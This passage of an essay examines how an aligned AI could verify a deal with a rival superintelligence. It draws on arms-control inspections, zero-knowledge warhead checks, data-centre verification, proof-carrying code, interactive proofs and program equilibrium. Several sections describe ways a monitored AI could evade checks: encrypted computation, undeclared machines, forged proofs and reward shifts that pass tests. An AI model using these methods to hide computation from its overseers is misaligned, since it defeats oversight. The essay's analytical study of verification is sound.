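An inspector who could go anywhere at any time would catch more breaches, but states rarely grant each other this right. Coe and Vaynman argue that the access needed to detect cheating also shows the other side how to attack. An agreement therefore requires enough access to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would do better by exploiting what it has learned. Sometimes no level of access meets both conditions. In their account, this helps explain why rival states so seldom agree to limit arms races, even though arms races are expensive and states should nearly always prefer an agreement. Fear of secret cheating can't fully explain it, because if access were harmless, a state could keep opening up its territory until the other side was satisfied.

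Iraq is their most striking example. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Yet it continued to obstruct inspectors, almost always at Saddam's palaces or at sites connected with the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding weapons programmes and protecting Saddam. The United States was trying to have Saddam overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and senior officials discuss the danger inspectors posed to the regime. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

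Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but never agreed on limits for armies or air forces. Spies and newspapers could follow the construction of a battleship, so the naval treaties did not need inspections. Limits on aircraft would have needed them, because a factory that made civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers. France insisted on inspections, but Britain refused, partly because inspections would have exposed how few military supplies it had, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

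The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspections under the 1987 treaty that banned their land-based intermediate-range missiles. The Americans had first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that they couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The final treaty allowed narrower inspections. At one Soviet missile factory, a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the plant was banned without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles.

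These cases are good evidence that governments worry about what inspectors will learn. Coe and Vaynman also claim that this worry was decisive in Iraq and that the war would otherwise have been avoided, which is harder to establish. They note that the arms races they study account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but this figure doesn't show how much of that spending safer inspections would have prevented.

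The problem could be worse between two superintelligences. An inspector that can read what a computer is running might be able to copy it or find a way to sabotage it, and the rival's computers may hold its weapons and its mind. In Tomasik's example, the welfarists preferred a compromise worth 60 to an even chance of winning everything, worth 50. If they learned enough from inspections to raise their chance of winning to 70 percent, fighting would be worth 70 and they would abandon the compromise. A rival that refuses inspections might therefore be hiding a breach, or it might just fear what the inspectors would learn.

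Coe and Vaynman's model also implies that if inspections revealed nothing of military value, the two sides could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. But this assumes that enough access will reveal any breach. Coe and Vaynman point out that inspectors could have blanketed Iraq for far less than the cost of the war. Searching a galaxy for a one-watt computer would be much harder.

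### Proving a match without showing the object

Coe and Vaynman suggest leaving inspections to a third party that reports only whether a state is complying. Both sides would have to trust the third party, and the CIA's penetration of the inspection teams in Iraq shows why they might not. Another approach is to design a measurement that produces no secret information.

Ordinary measurements can expose secrets. In the 1989 Black Sea Experiment, the Soviet Union let American scientists measure the gamma rays from one of its warheads. The resulting publications probably contain the most precise public information about how a real nuclear weapon is built, according to *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026).

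A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Cryptographers developed such proofs for mathematical statements. Glaser, Barak and Goldston adapt the idea to physical objects in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, and explain it with marbles. Alice wants to convince Bob that two bags contain the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, choosing a large random number for each pair and putting that many marbles in both buckets. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles in them. If Alice has rigged one pair, he has a 90 percent chance of catching her. She then empties one bag into each of the two remaining buckets, and Bob counts the marbles in both. If the totals match, the bags held the same number. But he can't work out what that number was,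 because he doesn't know how many marbles were already in the buckets.

Their 2014 paper in *Nature*, *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, applies this principle to neutrons. An inspector who fires a beam of neutrons through a warhead and records how many come out at each point gets a picture of the inside. To prevent this, the host secretly preloads the detectors with the negative of that picture. Suppose a detector would count 1,000 neutrons with nothing in the way and 400 with a genuine warhead in front of it. The host preloads it with 600. If the inspected warhead is genuine, the beam adds 400, and every detector ends up at about 1,000. The inspector sees a blank picture, which they could have predicted beforehand.

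A dishonest host might bring a fake warhead and detectors preloaded to match it. To prevent this, the inspector also tests a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine, and randomly decides which set of detectors to use with each object. With one reference and one fake, there is a 50 percent chance that the inspector mismatches the detectors and objects, in which case the pictures don't come out blank. Each repetition halves the host's chance of escaping detection, so after five rounds it is about 3 percent, ignoring measurement errors.

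*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) tested the method on patterns of 2-inch aluminium and steel cubes hidden under a hood. The seven detectors recorded neutrons by forming bubbles, so they had no electronics for either side to tamper with. A matching pattern gave a blank result. Swapping the pattern from left to right, adding a steel cube or removing one showed up clearly. Replacing one steel cube with aluminium was harder to detect, because a matching pattern would give a result that far from blank by chance about 1.3 percent of the time. The team recommended a stricter test or more repetitions for such cases.

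Fast neutrons are also poor at distinguishing isotopes, including the plutonium isotopes whose proportions differ between weapons-grade material and the cheaper reactor grade. Engel and Danagoulian used slower neutrons, which different isotopes absorb at different energies, and put a filter of secret composition in the beam to hide the details. They tested the method on molybdenum and tungsten instead of plutonium. Objects with the wrong mixture failed after about five minutes of measurement each. A box designed to look like the genuine cylinder from the front passed at first, but failed when the researchers turned it by 45 and 90 degrees. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) adds an analogue technique as a second layer of protection for the secrets. That experiment also used simple test objects, and no one has yet done a demonstration with plutonium.

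Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, reviewed the original method in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*. They point out that it proves only that objects are alike. If the reference is not a real warhead, every object could be an empty container and still pass. A failed test can also reveal secrets, because the picture is no longer blank. Even an honest host runs this risk if an object is slightly out of position. If the neutron beam failed to switch on, the inspector would see the whole preloaded negative. Repeating a test is quick in cryptography, but a neutron measurement could take hours.

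The aligned AI could use a similar method to check that a machine is running an approved program. The two agents would agree on a painless program as the reference, and the rival would prove that each of its declared computers was running an exact copy and had no capacity left for anything else. Confirming that a computer is running a permitted program is easier than ruling out every forbidden one. But the aligned AI would first have to be sure that the reference program was painless, just as the arms inspectors have to be sure that their reference warhead is real. It would also have to find any undeclared computers.

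### Designs for data centres

Researchers are now designing similar checks for data centres, so that rival states could make agreements about AI. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes one existing technology, confidential computing, which uses special hardware to run a program on private data and show only the result. Both sides can inspect the program beforehand, which is an advantage over human visitors, whose memories no one can inspect. The non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have demonstrated the approach on private data from more than one organisation. Harack considers it good enough for commercial AI models, but doubts that current versions would withstand a determined attack by the United States or China.

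For more sensitive secrets, Harack proposes adding cryptographic commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. For each computation, a state's computers would produce a short code that commits the state to the data without revealing them. The state would later bring the data to a secure data centre that both sides oversee. The centre would check the data against the codes, run the other side's tests on them and release only the verdict. The tests can stay secret too, which makes it harder to design a computation that passes them while defeating their purpose. Harack expects a complete system to take a few more years of research, engineering and policymaking. Researchers have also proposed commitments for arms treaties, so that a state could fix its declaration at the start and reveal it in phases. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) presents its system as an addition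 to on-site inspections, which states would still need.

Naci Cankaya's draft proposal, nicknamed the Glass Perimeter, assumes that rival states will never trust the same chips. Each side uses its own computers, and the two sets communicate only by light. A passive glass splitter copies everything that leaves the data centre to the inspecting side's computer, which may send out only a numbered and signed fingerprint of each output. The inspecting side then picks outputs to audit in a sealed room inside the data centre, from which only the verdict leaves. There, both sides rerun the computation from the original inputs, check that it produces the same fingerprint, and examine whether the treaty allowed it.

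The Glass Perimeter is still early in development, though most of the remaining work seems to be engineering with existing components. Cankaya designed it for AI models that are already trained and answering requests. Training is harder to audit because thousands of chips constantly exchange data, and a rerun would have to reproduce the result exactly.

If n random audits find no violation, the inspecting side can be 95 percent confident that less than 3/n of the outputs break the rules. That limit is 1 percent after 300 clean audits and 0.03 percent after 10,000, however large the data centre is. This may be good enough for a treaty on AI, but a small fraction of a superintelligence's computing could still contain an enormous amount of suffering. If a rival used the Sun's entire output, 0.03 percent of it would be billions of times the power that humanity now controls.

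The audits also start from the data that leaves the building. This makes sense for detecting an AI that helps someone build a weapon, since the instructions have to get out before anyone can use them. But a suffering mind can exist entirely inside the machine without sending out any data. To rule that out, the aligned AI would need an account of what every chip in the building was doing at every moment.

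## Checking whether a computation is one the deal forbids

Even if the rival handed over a complete and honest record of what every chip had done, the aligned AI would still have to decide whether any of it broke the deal. A deal that only says "no suffering" isn't specific enough, because the two agents may disagree about which computations involve suffering, and the rival has no reason to interpret the phrase generously. They need a rule that gives the same result whichever of them applies it.

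The aligned AI and its rival can write a rule forbidding certain computations without agreeing on a theory of consciousness. The rival only has to know which computations it must not run and how much it loses by complying. The aligned AI bears the risk that the rule is wrong.

### A cap, a list or a test for suffering

The easiest rule to write is a cap on the energy or memory that the rival may use. But Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that digital minds could get far more welfare out of the same resources than humans do. They mostly discuss extraordinarily happy minds, but much of the argument applies equally to miserable ones. On fast hardware, a mind might think thousands or even millions of times faster than a human, and so experience thousands of years in one. Shulman and Bostrom also think misery outside the human range might be possible.

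If a deal caps energy use, a rival that halves its energy use and runs twice as many minds per joule stays under the cap and causes as much suffering as before. The cap encourages this, since a rival with less energy will try to get more out of each joule.

The two agents could instead draw up a list of permitted programs and forbid everything else. But many programs can run their data as instructions. If the list includes a general enough physics simulator, an agent approved to use it for designing engines could load in the position of every atom in a brain and simulate that brain without changing a byte of the program. The list would therefore have to restrict inputs as well, or include only programs too limited to simulate a mind. It would also be a heavy burden on a superintelligence that often rewrites its own software, because the other side would have to approve every new version.

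A direct test would look for the features that make a computation suffer, such as a signal that works like pain. Of the three rules, only this one targets what the aligned AI cares about, but nobody knows which features to look for, and a rival could disguise many of the obvious candidates. If the test forbids training software agents with negative rewards, for example, the rival could add 10 to every reward, turning a punishment of −8 into a reward of 2. As Shulman and Bostrom note, adding a constant to a utility function does not affect choices. In a task that never ends, the agents would learn to behave exactly as before, and there is no obvious reason they would suffer less. A test that looked for reports of pain would be even easier to pass, since the rival could remove the reports without reducing the pain.

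A rule that forbids too little or too much can ruin the trade. If the rule stops only 40 percent of the suffering, and the aligned AI values the reduction in proportion, the change is worth 4 units to it instead of 10, and it loses by giving up 5. If the rule also forbids harmless programs, the rival loses more by complying, as it would under a ban on using a whole star, and may refuse an offer of 5.

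### Kernel and context

Whatever rule they choose, the agents have to trust the check. One way to divide that trust is between the kernel, which is the checking mechanism, and the context, which is everything that connects the mechanism's verdict to the original promise. For example, some drivers convicted of drink-driving have to blow into a device before their car will start. The kernel is the device, which has to measure alcohol correctly. The context includes the assumptions that the driver is the one blowing and doesn't own a second car. Even thorough testing of the device won't reveal whether the driver owns a second car.

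Kernels sometimes have bugs. Tristan Stérin used an AI model to look for bugs in several proof assistants, which are programs that check mathematical proofs step by step, and found seven ways to get one of them, Rocq, to accept a proof of a false statement. The bugs are now fixed. Running the same proof through several independently written checkers makes such errors less dangerous, and two superintelligences could each write their own checker and accept only proofs that pass both.

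A failure of context can happen even if the kernel is perfect. In 2016, attackers took about $50 million from The DAO, an investment fund run by software on the Ethereum blockchain, by exploiting a bug in its code. A proof that the code met its specification might have prevented the theft. In 2022, the Terra cryptocurrency system collapsed, losing about $45 billion in market value within a week. Its code had worked as written, but people stopped believing that its trading mechanism could keep one of its coins worth a dollar. No proof about the code would have helped.

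Even in pure mathematics, people have to check that a formal statement means what they think it means. The cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that machine-checked proofs are very sensitive to how the theorem is formulated, and that checking the formulation often takes human experts. Mathematicians can at least compare the formulation with an established theorem, whereas people checking a formal definition of suffering in a computer program have no established definition to compare it with.

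### Why no general test can exist

Even if the agents agree exactly which process, F, the deal forbids, the aligned AI cannot have a checker that determines, for every program, whether it would ever run F. Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless every program has it or none does.

For example, a program could search the whole numbers for a solution to some equation and run F if it finds one. The search itself is presumably painless, so the program breaks the rule exactly when the equation has a solution. A checker that worked on every program could therefore tell whether any given equation has a solution in whole numbers. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no algorithm can do this for every equation. The proof covers all algorithms, including any that a superintelligence could write.

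(Strictly, Rice's theorem is about what a program computes, while suffering may depend on how the program computes it. The example covers both cases, because it asks only whether F ever runs.)

Real computers have limited memory, so in principle a checker could run a program until it either started F or returned to an earlier state and began to repeat itself. This is hopeless in practice because a memory of just 300 bits has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. It is also morally objectionable if running F causes suffering, since the checker will cause the suffering it is looking for. Audits that rerun a computation have the same problem, because they would repeat any suffering the computation caused.

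### Making the rival bring a proof

Rice's theorem still allows a deal to require that the rival supply a proof that a program behaves well before running it. George Necula and Peter Lee developed this idea, called proof-carrying code, in the 1990s so that a computer could safely accept programs from untrusted sources.

The two agents first write the rule in a formal language and agree on a small program that checks proofs. The rival then writes the software it wants to run, together with a proof that the software obeys the rule. The checker checks whether each line of the proof follows from earlier ones by a permitted step. The machine runs the software if every line passes and blocks it otherwise.

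The checker only has to verify a proof that a program is safe, which is mechanical, rather than work out for itself whether it is. But it also rejects safe programs whose authors can't prove that they are safe. For example, if the earlier search program were given Fermat's equation, xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ with n greater than 2, it would never find a solution in positive whole numbers, so it would never run F. Pierre de Fermat asserted in about 1637 that there is no solution, but Andrew Wiles didn't publish a proof until 1995, so the checker would have had to reject this harmless program for more than 350 years.

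Some safe programs can't be proven safe. If they all could, the aligned AI could settle every case by searching through all possible proofs while it waited to see whether F ran. The rival can usually avoid this problem by writing software that is easy to prove safe.

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose building powerful AI so that it provably meets requirements that humans specify. They call this the only path that guarantees control, and they expect AI to do much of the proving. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark reported that when humans supplied only the specification, AI could write a program and prove it correct 27 percent of the time in the programming language Lean, 44 percent in Rust and 82 percent in Dafny. On an easier task, the success rate had risen from 68 to 96 percent in a year. Tegmark expected all these numbers to rise quickly, and proving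 things about software should be routine for a superintelligence.

Critics of the proposal doubt that it will give strong guarantees soon, because a proof is about a mathematical model, which the real system may not match. In a moral trade, the weak points would be the rule and the hardware. It is easy to write "this machine runs only listed code and uses at most a trillion bits of memory" in a formal language, but hard to write "nothing in this machine suffers." The whole scheme also depends on the rival's chips refusing to run unproved programs, and the rival may have built those chips itself.

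### Checking a stronger agent's work

The aligned AI does not have to be as capable as the rival to check the rival's claims. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that its AI found on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Finding the attack was much harder than verifying it, which Green calls extremely easy because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret keys.

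Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to do something similar for matrix multiplication, which many larger computations use repeatedly. A matrix here is a square table of numbers with n rows and n columns. The product of two matrices has n² entries, and the ordinary method needs n multiplications for each, or n³ in total. Faster methods exist, but on large matrices they also take many more than n² steps.

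Suppose the rival claims that C is the product of A and B. After the rival commits to C, the aligned AI picks a list x of n random zeros and ones. It multiplies B by x, then A by the result, which gives A(Bx). It also multiplies C by x, which gives Cx. If A(Bx) and Cx differ, the rival's claim is false.

For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The rival changes the 50 to 51. There are four possible choices of x.

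| Random list x | A(Bx) | Cx | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Error missed |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Error missed |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Error caught |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Error caught |

At least half of the possible lists x expose an error in C, whatever the size of the matrix. If C is wrong in some column, we can sort the lists into pairs that differ only in the corresponding position. Switching that position from 0 to 1 changes A(Bx) and Cx by different amounts, so the two results can't agree for both lists in a pair, and at least one of those lists exposes the error.

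A single round therefore misses a false claim at most half the time, and 20 independent rounds miss it less than one time in a million. *Proof-of-work certificates that can be efficiently computed in the cloud* (2018) notes that repeating the test can make the chance of a miss as small as desired. Each round takes about 3n² steps. If n is a million, the ordinary method needs 10¹⁸ multiplications, while 20 rounds of checking need about 6 × 10¹³ steps, roughly 17,000 times fewer. According to *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* (2013), the rival does no extra work because it only has to hand over the answer.

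The one-in-a-million bound holds however intelligent the rival is, as long as it can't predict x. A rival that knew x in advance could easily construct a wrong answer that passed. In the numerical example, where the rival gains 2 by cheating, a penalty of 2.000003 would deter a lie this unlikely to succeed.

### From one product to any computation

A proof system is sound if a false claim almost never passes. In an interactive proof, a prover answers a verifier's random questions, and the proof is sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power. *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) adds the practical requirement that checking take less work than any known way of computing the answer.

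The protocols covered by *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) use low-degree polynomials. For example, let f(a, b) = 2a + b + 3ab. When a and b are each 0 or 1, the four values of f are 0, 1, 2 and 6, which add up to 9. Suppose the rival claims that the total is 10.

The aligned AI asks for a formula that gives the sum over b for any value of a. The correct formula is 7a + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 9. The rival needs values that add up to 10, so it has to lie again, for example with 8a + 1. The aligned AI picks a random number for a, say 5. The rival's formula gives 41, but the correct value is 36. So the rival has to defend the false claim that f(5, 0) + f(5, 1) = 41.

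The aligned AI asks for a formula for f(5, b). The correct formula is 10 + 16b, but the rival needs one whose values at b = 0 and b = 1 add up to 41, so it offers 10 + 21b. The aligned AI then picks another random number for b, say 7, for which the rival's formula gives 157. The aligned AI works out f(5, 7) for itself, gets 122, and knows that the rival has lied.

Each false formula and the true one are both straight lines, so they cross at most once. The rival escapes detection only if a random number falls on a crossing. If the aligned AI chooses from a million numbers, the chance of this is at most one in a million per round. With 50 variables instead of two, the sum has more than 10¹⁵ terms, but the aligned AI needs only 50 rounds and one evaluation of f.

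Researchers can turn a wide range of computations into sums like this. In 1990, Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, proved that a verifier with modest computing power can check any claim that a computer could settle with a reasonable amount of memory, even if settling it would take astronomically long. Here "modest" and "reasonable" mean that the time or memory grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For instance, a rival could prove that a program will never enter a forbidden state, provided the forbidden states are easy to recognise.

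The prover may need an astronomically long time too, which is a problem even for a superintelligence. Later protocols avoid this for many ordinary computations, especially those that split into parts a computer can run in parallel. They can also require less communication than Freivalds' test. If the rival multiplies a matrix by itself many times, Freivalds' test requires it to send every intermediate matrix. The protocol in *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* doesn't.

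### Proofs that rest on cryptography

Interaction is slow over long distances. With a rival 900 light-years away, 50 rounds of questions and answers would take 90,000 years. The aligned AI could station a representative near the rival to ask the questions, but it would have to be sure that the rival hadn't tampered with the representative.

A succinct argument avoids the wait because the rival sends one short file that anyone can check at any time without asking questions. But its soundness depends on limits on the prover's computing power. *State of the Art Report* (2023) defines an argument system as one that rejects false claims from every prover that runs in polynomial time, which roughly means every prover with realistic computing power. A more powerful prover can break the underlying cryptographic assumptions and may be able to produce a proof of a false claim that passes the check.

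Those assumptions are that certain mathematical problems are too hard for anyone to solve in practice. Nobody has proved any of them. The evidence for them is that many people have tried to solve the problems and failed, from which we can infer little about what a superintelligence could do.

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) gave an example in December of how this evidence can mislead. Their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed", so the affected systems had been weaker than their users believed for as long as people had relied on them. The weaknesses don't affect newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public.

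Anthropic and OpenAI reported what they found to the US government. A rival that found a similar weakness in the argument system behind a moral trade would have a strong reason to keep it secret, because it could forge proofs of compliance for as long as the deal lasted. The aligned AI could try to break the system before relying on it. If it were about as capable as the rival and failed after trying hard, that would be better evidence that the system is secure than decades of failed human attempts, though the rival might still have found a weakness that the aligned AI missed.

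The cryptographic commitments that Harack proposes for data centres have a related weakness. A commitment should hide the data and also prevent the sender from changing it. Cryptographers have shown that no ordinary exchange of messages can guarantee both against parties with unlimited computing power, so at least one guarantee has to rest on an assumption. If that assumption fails, the aligned AI might be able to read the rival's secrets, or the rival might be able to swap the data after committing to it.

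A cryptographic commitment can reveal what it was meant to hide if it is used carelessly, even when the mathematics is sound. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) describes how the cryptocurrency executive Charles Hoskinson published a hash, or scrambled code, of the title of an unreleased Anthropic paper so that he could later prove he had known it. Michael DeBono recovered the title with the help of two AI models, essentially by guessing plausible titles until one produced the same hash. Adding a long random number to the title before hashing it would have prevented this.

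The aligned AI should therefore prefer interactive proofs for the most important claims, because they remain sound whatever the rival discovers. It could use succinct arguments where a forgery would do less damage, or where the two AIs are too far apart to exchange messages back and forth.

### What a proof leaves out

None of these proofs shows how the rival did its work. Freivalds' test shows that C is the product of A and B, but the result would be the same whether the rival found C by ordinary arithmetic or by setting a million suffering minds to work on it. This is a serious gap, because the deal is entirely about methods. The rival can offer a stronger proof, that an approved program leads from the agreed input to the output it reported, but even this doesn't show that the rival's hardware ran only that program.

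The aligned AI could try to leave a computer no spare memory for anything but the approved program. Suppose a declared machine has a trillion bits of memory and the approved program needs a tenth of them. The aligned AI fills the rest with random bits, which the rival can't compress, and repeatedly asks for the value of a randomly chosen one. If the rival has erased half of the random bits to make space, it has to guess half the time, so only 75 percent of its answers are right on average. Its chance of answering 20 in a row correctly is about 0.3 percent.

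The rival could keep the random bits on another machine and fetch them when asked. A strict deadline limits how far away that machine can be. If answers are due within a microsecond, it must be within 150 metres, because no signal can make a longer round trip in that time.

This works only on machines that the aligned AI knows about. A rival can prove what its declared computers are doing while it runs the forbidden process on an undeclared one. The aligned AI still has to search for hidden sites, because it can't use waste heat to put an upper limit on the rival's total computing power and then subtract the part that the proofs account for.

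### Encrypted minds

A rival could also run a forbidden computation in plain view by using homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting them. A toy version uses the numbers from 0 to 99, starting again at 0 after 99. To encrypt 12 and 30, the owner adds a secret number to each, say 41 and 77, and gets 53 and 7. Someone who knows neither secret can add 53 and 7 to get 60. The owner then subtracts both secrets and gets 42, which is 12 + 30.

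Craig Gentry showed in 2009 how to add and multiply encrypted numbers as many times as necessary without decrypting them, which is enough for any computation, including, in principle, a mind. An inspector could watch every operation and see only numbers that look random. The sequence of operations would reveal little if the machine were simulating a general-purpose processor, since the program would then be part of the encrypted data.

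Encryption on this scale takes a lot of extra computation, since today's methods typically make a computation at least thousands of times slower. The rival in the numerical example gains only 2 units from the forbidden process and would lose many times that by encrypting everything. The danger is greater if the rival values suffering for its own sake or discovers a much more efficient encryption method.

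The aligned AI might be able to break the encryption. Most practical forms of homomorphic encryption rely on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by its AI, for some of these problems. Aaronson's first reaction was that two important types of lattice problem, Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, could no longer count as hard for quantum computers. He later added a qualification, quoted in Tsai's *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (2026), that the attack's running time also grows exponentially with a quantity called the lattice's rank.

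CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, explains that the attack exploits the extra algebraic structure that designers give some lattices for efficiency. Against current US standards, the attack would take vastly more computation than earlier attacks, which are already far from feasible. The cryptographers expect it to improve. But Anthropic found no better attack on lattices without that structure, and some of its other results strengthen the case that those lattices are secure. A rival worried about the aligned AI's quantum computers could switch to such lattices and accept the loss of efficiency.

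A deal could instead forbid encrypted computation unless it came with a proof that the hidden program was permitted. Zero-knowledge proofs can show this without revealing the program. Some people argue that refusing to provide such a proof is evidence of guilt. They expect agents whose computations are entirely harmless to offer proofs to avoid suspicion. The agents who remain silent are then worse on average, so the best of them have a reason to offer proofs too, and this continues until only the worst stay silent.

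The argument assumes that proofs are easy to produce and believable, and that silent agents have nothing else to fear. But an encrypted civilisation might fear for its security, as Saddam Hussein's government did when it obstructed inspectors. Others might, for instance, destroy it for failing to meet their moral standards.

If the key is lost, even a cooperative rival can't provide a proof. Suppose the aligned AI finds a machine running an encrypted computation that nobody can read. If suffering depends only on which computation takes place, encryption doesn't prevent it, and the machine may contain happy people, tortured people or no one. Some people would replace the computation with one they know to be good, since the hidden one might be dreadful and is certainly inefficient. Others object that this could kill a whole population that wants to live, and that those inside have a right to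 be left alone. How strong that objection is depends on whether the inhabitants chose their situation, and a society's decision to encrypt itself doesn't show that everyone in it agreed.

There may be a way to help without the key. In common schemes, whoever runs an encrypted computation can also feed new data into it. The aligned AI could insert a copy of itself and extend the computation so that the copy can examine the hidden minds and relieve any suffering it finds. The copy would have to make sense of an unfamiliar world without instructions, and the aligned AI outside would never learn what it had found. The aligned AI would also need control of the hardware. If a rival still had the key and was willing to give up its hardware, it could more easily give up the key instead.

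## Conditional agreements between agents that read each other's code

The aligned AI can use proofs and inspections to learn what the rival's computers have done. If it can also read the code that determines what the rival will do next, it can make its payment depend on that code. The rival can likewise make stopping depend on the aligned AI's code, and this changes the prisoner's dilemma.

The argument that both agents will cheat assumes that neither agent's choice affects the other's. Under that assumption, the aligned AI saves 5 units by withholding payment, whatever the rival does. But if the rival's code stops the process only when the aligned AI's code is going to pay, an aligned AI that rewrites its code to save the 5 units loses the 10 it would have gained from the stop.

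From here on, cooperating means paying if you are the aligned AI and stopping if you are the rival.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) formalized this idea as a game. Each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. A computer runs both programs, and each can read the other as text. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game, meaning that neither player could do better by submitting a different program while the other's stayed the same.

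### Cooperating only with an exact copy

Tennenholtz's simplest program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and cheats otherwise. For the two AIs, the shared program would also have to specify which action each should take. The table compares this program with one that always cheats, with the aligned AI's payoff first.

| | Rival submits the exact-copy program | Rival submits "always cheat" |
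|---|---|---|
| **Aligned AI submits the exact-copy program** | 5, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Aligned AI submits "always cheat"** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If both submit the exact-copy program, the texts match and the trade goes ahead. If the aligned AI submits anything else, the rival's program carries on, and the aligned AI gets at most 0 instead of 5. If the rival submits anything else, it gets at most 0 instead of 3. Neither gains by changing its program, so the trade is an equilibrium, even though the agents meet only once and have no court to enforce the trade.

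This design is weak because it compares text. Two programs that differ by a single space will cheat each other, even if they otherwise behave identically. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, compare a population of such agents to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". This is less of a problem for two superintelligences, which have to negotiate terms anyway and could agree on a text at the same time. But neither could then fix even a bug in its program until the other had adopted the same change.

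### Cooperating on proof

Barasz and colleagues study a more flexible program called FairBot. It looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise cheats. If its proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that cheats it. The two programs can have different code and even be written in different programming languages.

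Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though the reasoning seems circular. Each will cooperate only if it can prove that the other will, which depends on what the other can prove about it. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) report asking about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what a similar program would do against a copy of itself. The two copies cooperate, but about 95 percent of respondents guessed that the search for a proof would fail and both would cheat.

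The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It says that if a formal system can prove the sentence "if S has a proof in this system, then S is true", then it can also prove S. A consistent system therefore can't prove that sentence for every S, only for statements it can prove anyway. This is surprising because one would hope that anything with a proof is true.

Let S be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If S had a proof, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates, and so would cooperate itself. This follows from their code, so the proof system can prove that if S has a proof, S is true. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove S. Both FairBots find the proof and cooperate.

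The argument behind the theorem uses a sentence L that refers to itself, which logicians know how to construct. L is the sentence "If L has a proof, then both agents cooperate."

1. Suppose L has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that L has one. Together with L itself, this gives a proof that both agents cooperate.
2. A proof that both agents cooperate makes both of them cooperate, because their programs act on it.
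3. So if L has a proof, both agents cooperate. This is exactly what L says, so steps 1 and 2 have just proved L.
4. L therefore has a proof, and both agents cooperate.

The argument depends on step 2. If L had said "If L has a proof, then the Moon is made of cheese", step 1 would still work, but step 2 would fail because proving that the Moon is made of cheese does not make it true. Step 2 works for the FairBots because they are built to make the corresponding statement true once they have a proof of it.

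Critch and colleagues analyse a version that can search only for proofs up to a certain length. They call it DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and show that two DUPOCs cooperate if the length limit is large enough. Each agent could hand the other a finished proof to check, as in proof-carrying code, since going through every possible text in alphabetical order would take far too long.

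The opposite design, CUPOD, cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will cheat. Two CUPODs cheat each other because the same theorem produces a proof that both will cheat, even though CUPOD seems the friendlier design. Critch and colleagues also conjectured that DUPOC cheats CUPOD, and Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved it for the proof system they use in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. The two programs must take opposite actions, because swapping "cooperate" and "cheat" throughout one gives the other. DUPOC never cooperates with a program that cheats it, so DUPOC must be the one that cheats.

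An agent that is about to show its code to a rival should refuse to cooperate unless it has proof that the rival will cooperate. Critch and colleagues suggest the same for human institutions that are about to reveal their inner workings.

FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally. In the moral trade, it would pay 5 units to a rival whose code stops the process even without payment. Barasz and colleagues propose PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program would cheat a program that always cheats. PrudentBot would therefore pay only a rival that continues the process when unpaid. This is some evidence of what the rival would have done without the deal, although a rival that expected the test could write its code to pass it.

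### Simulating the other side

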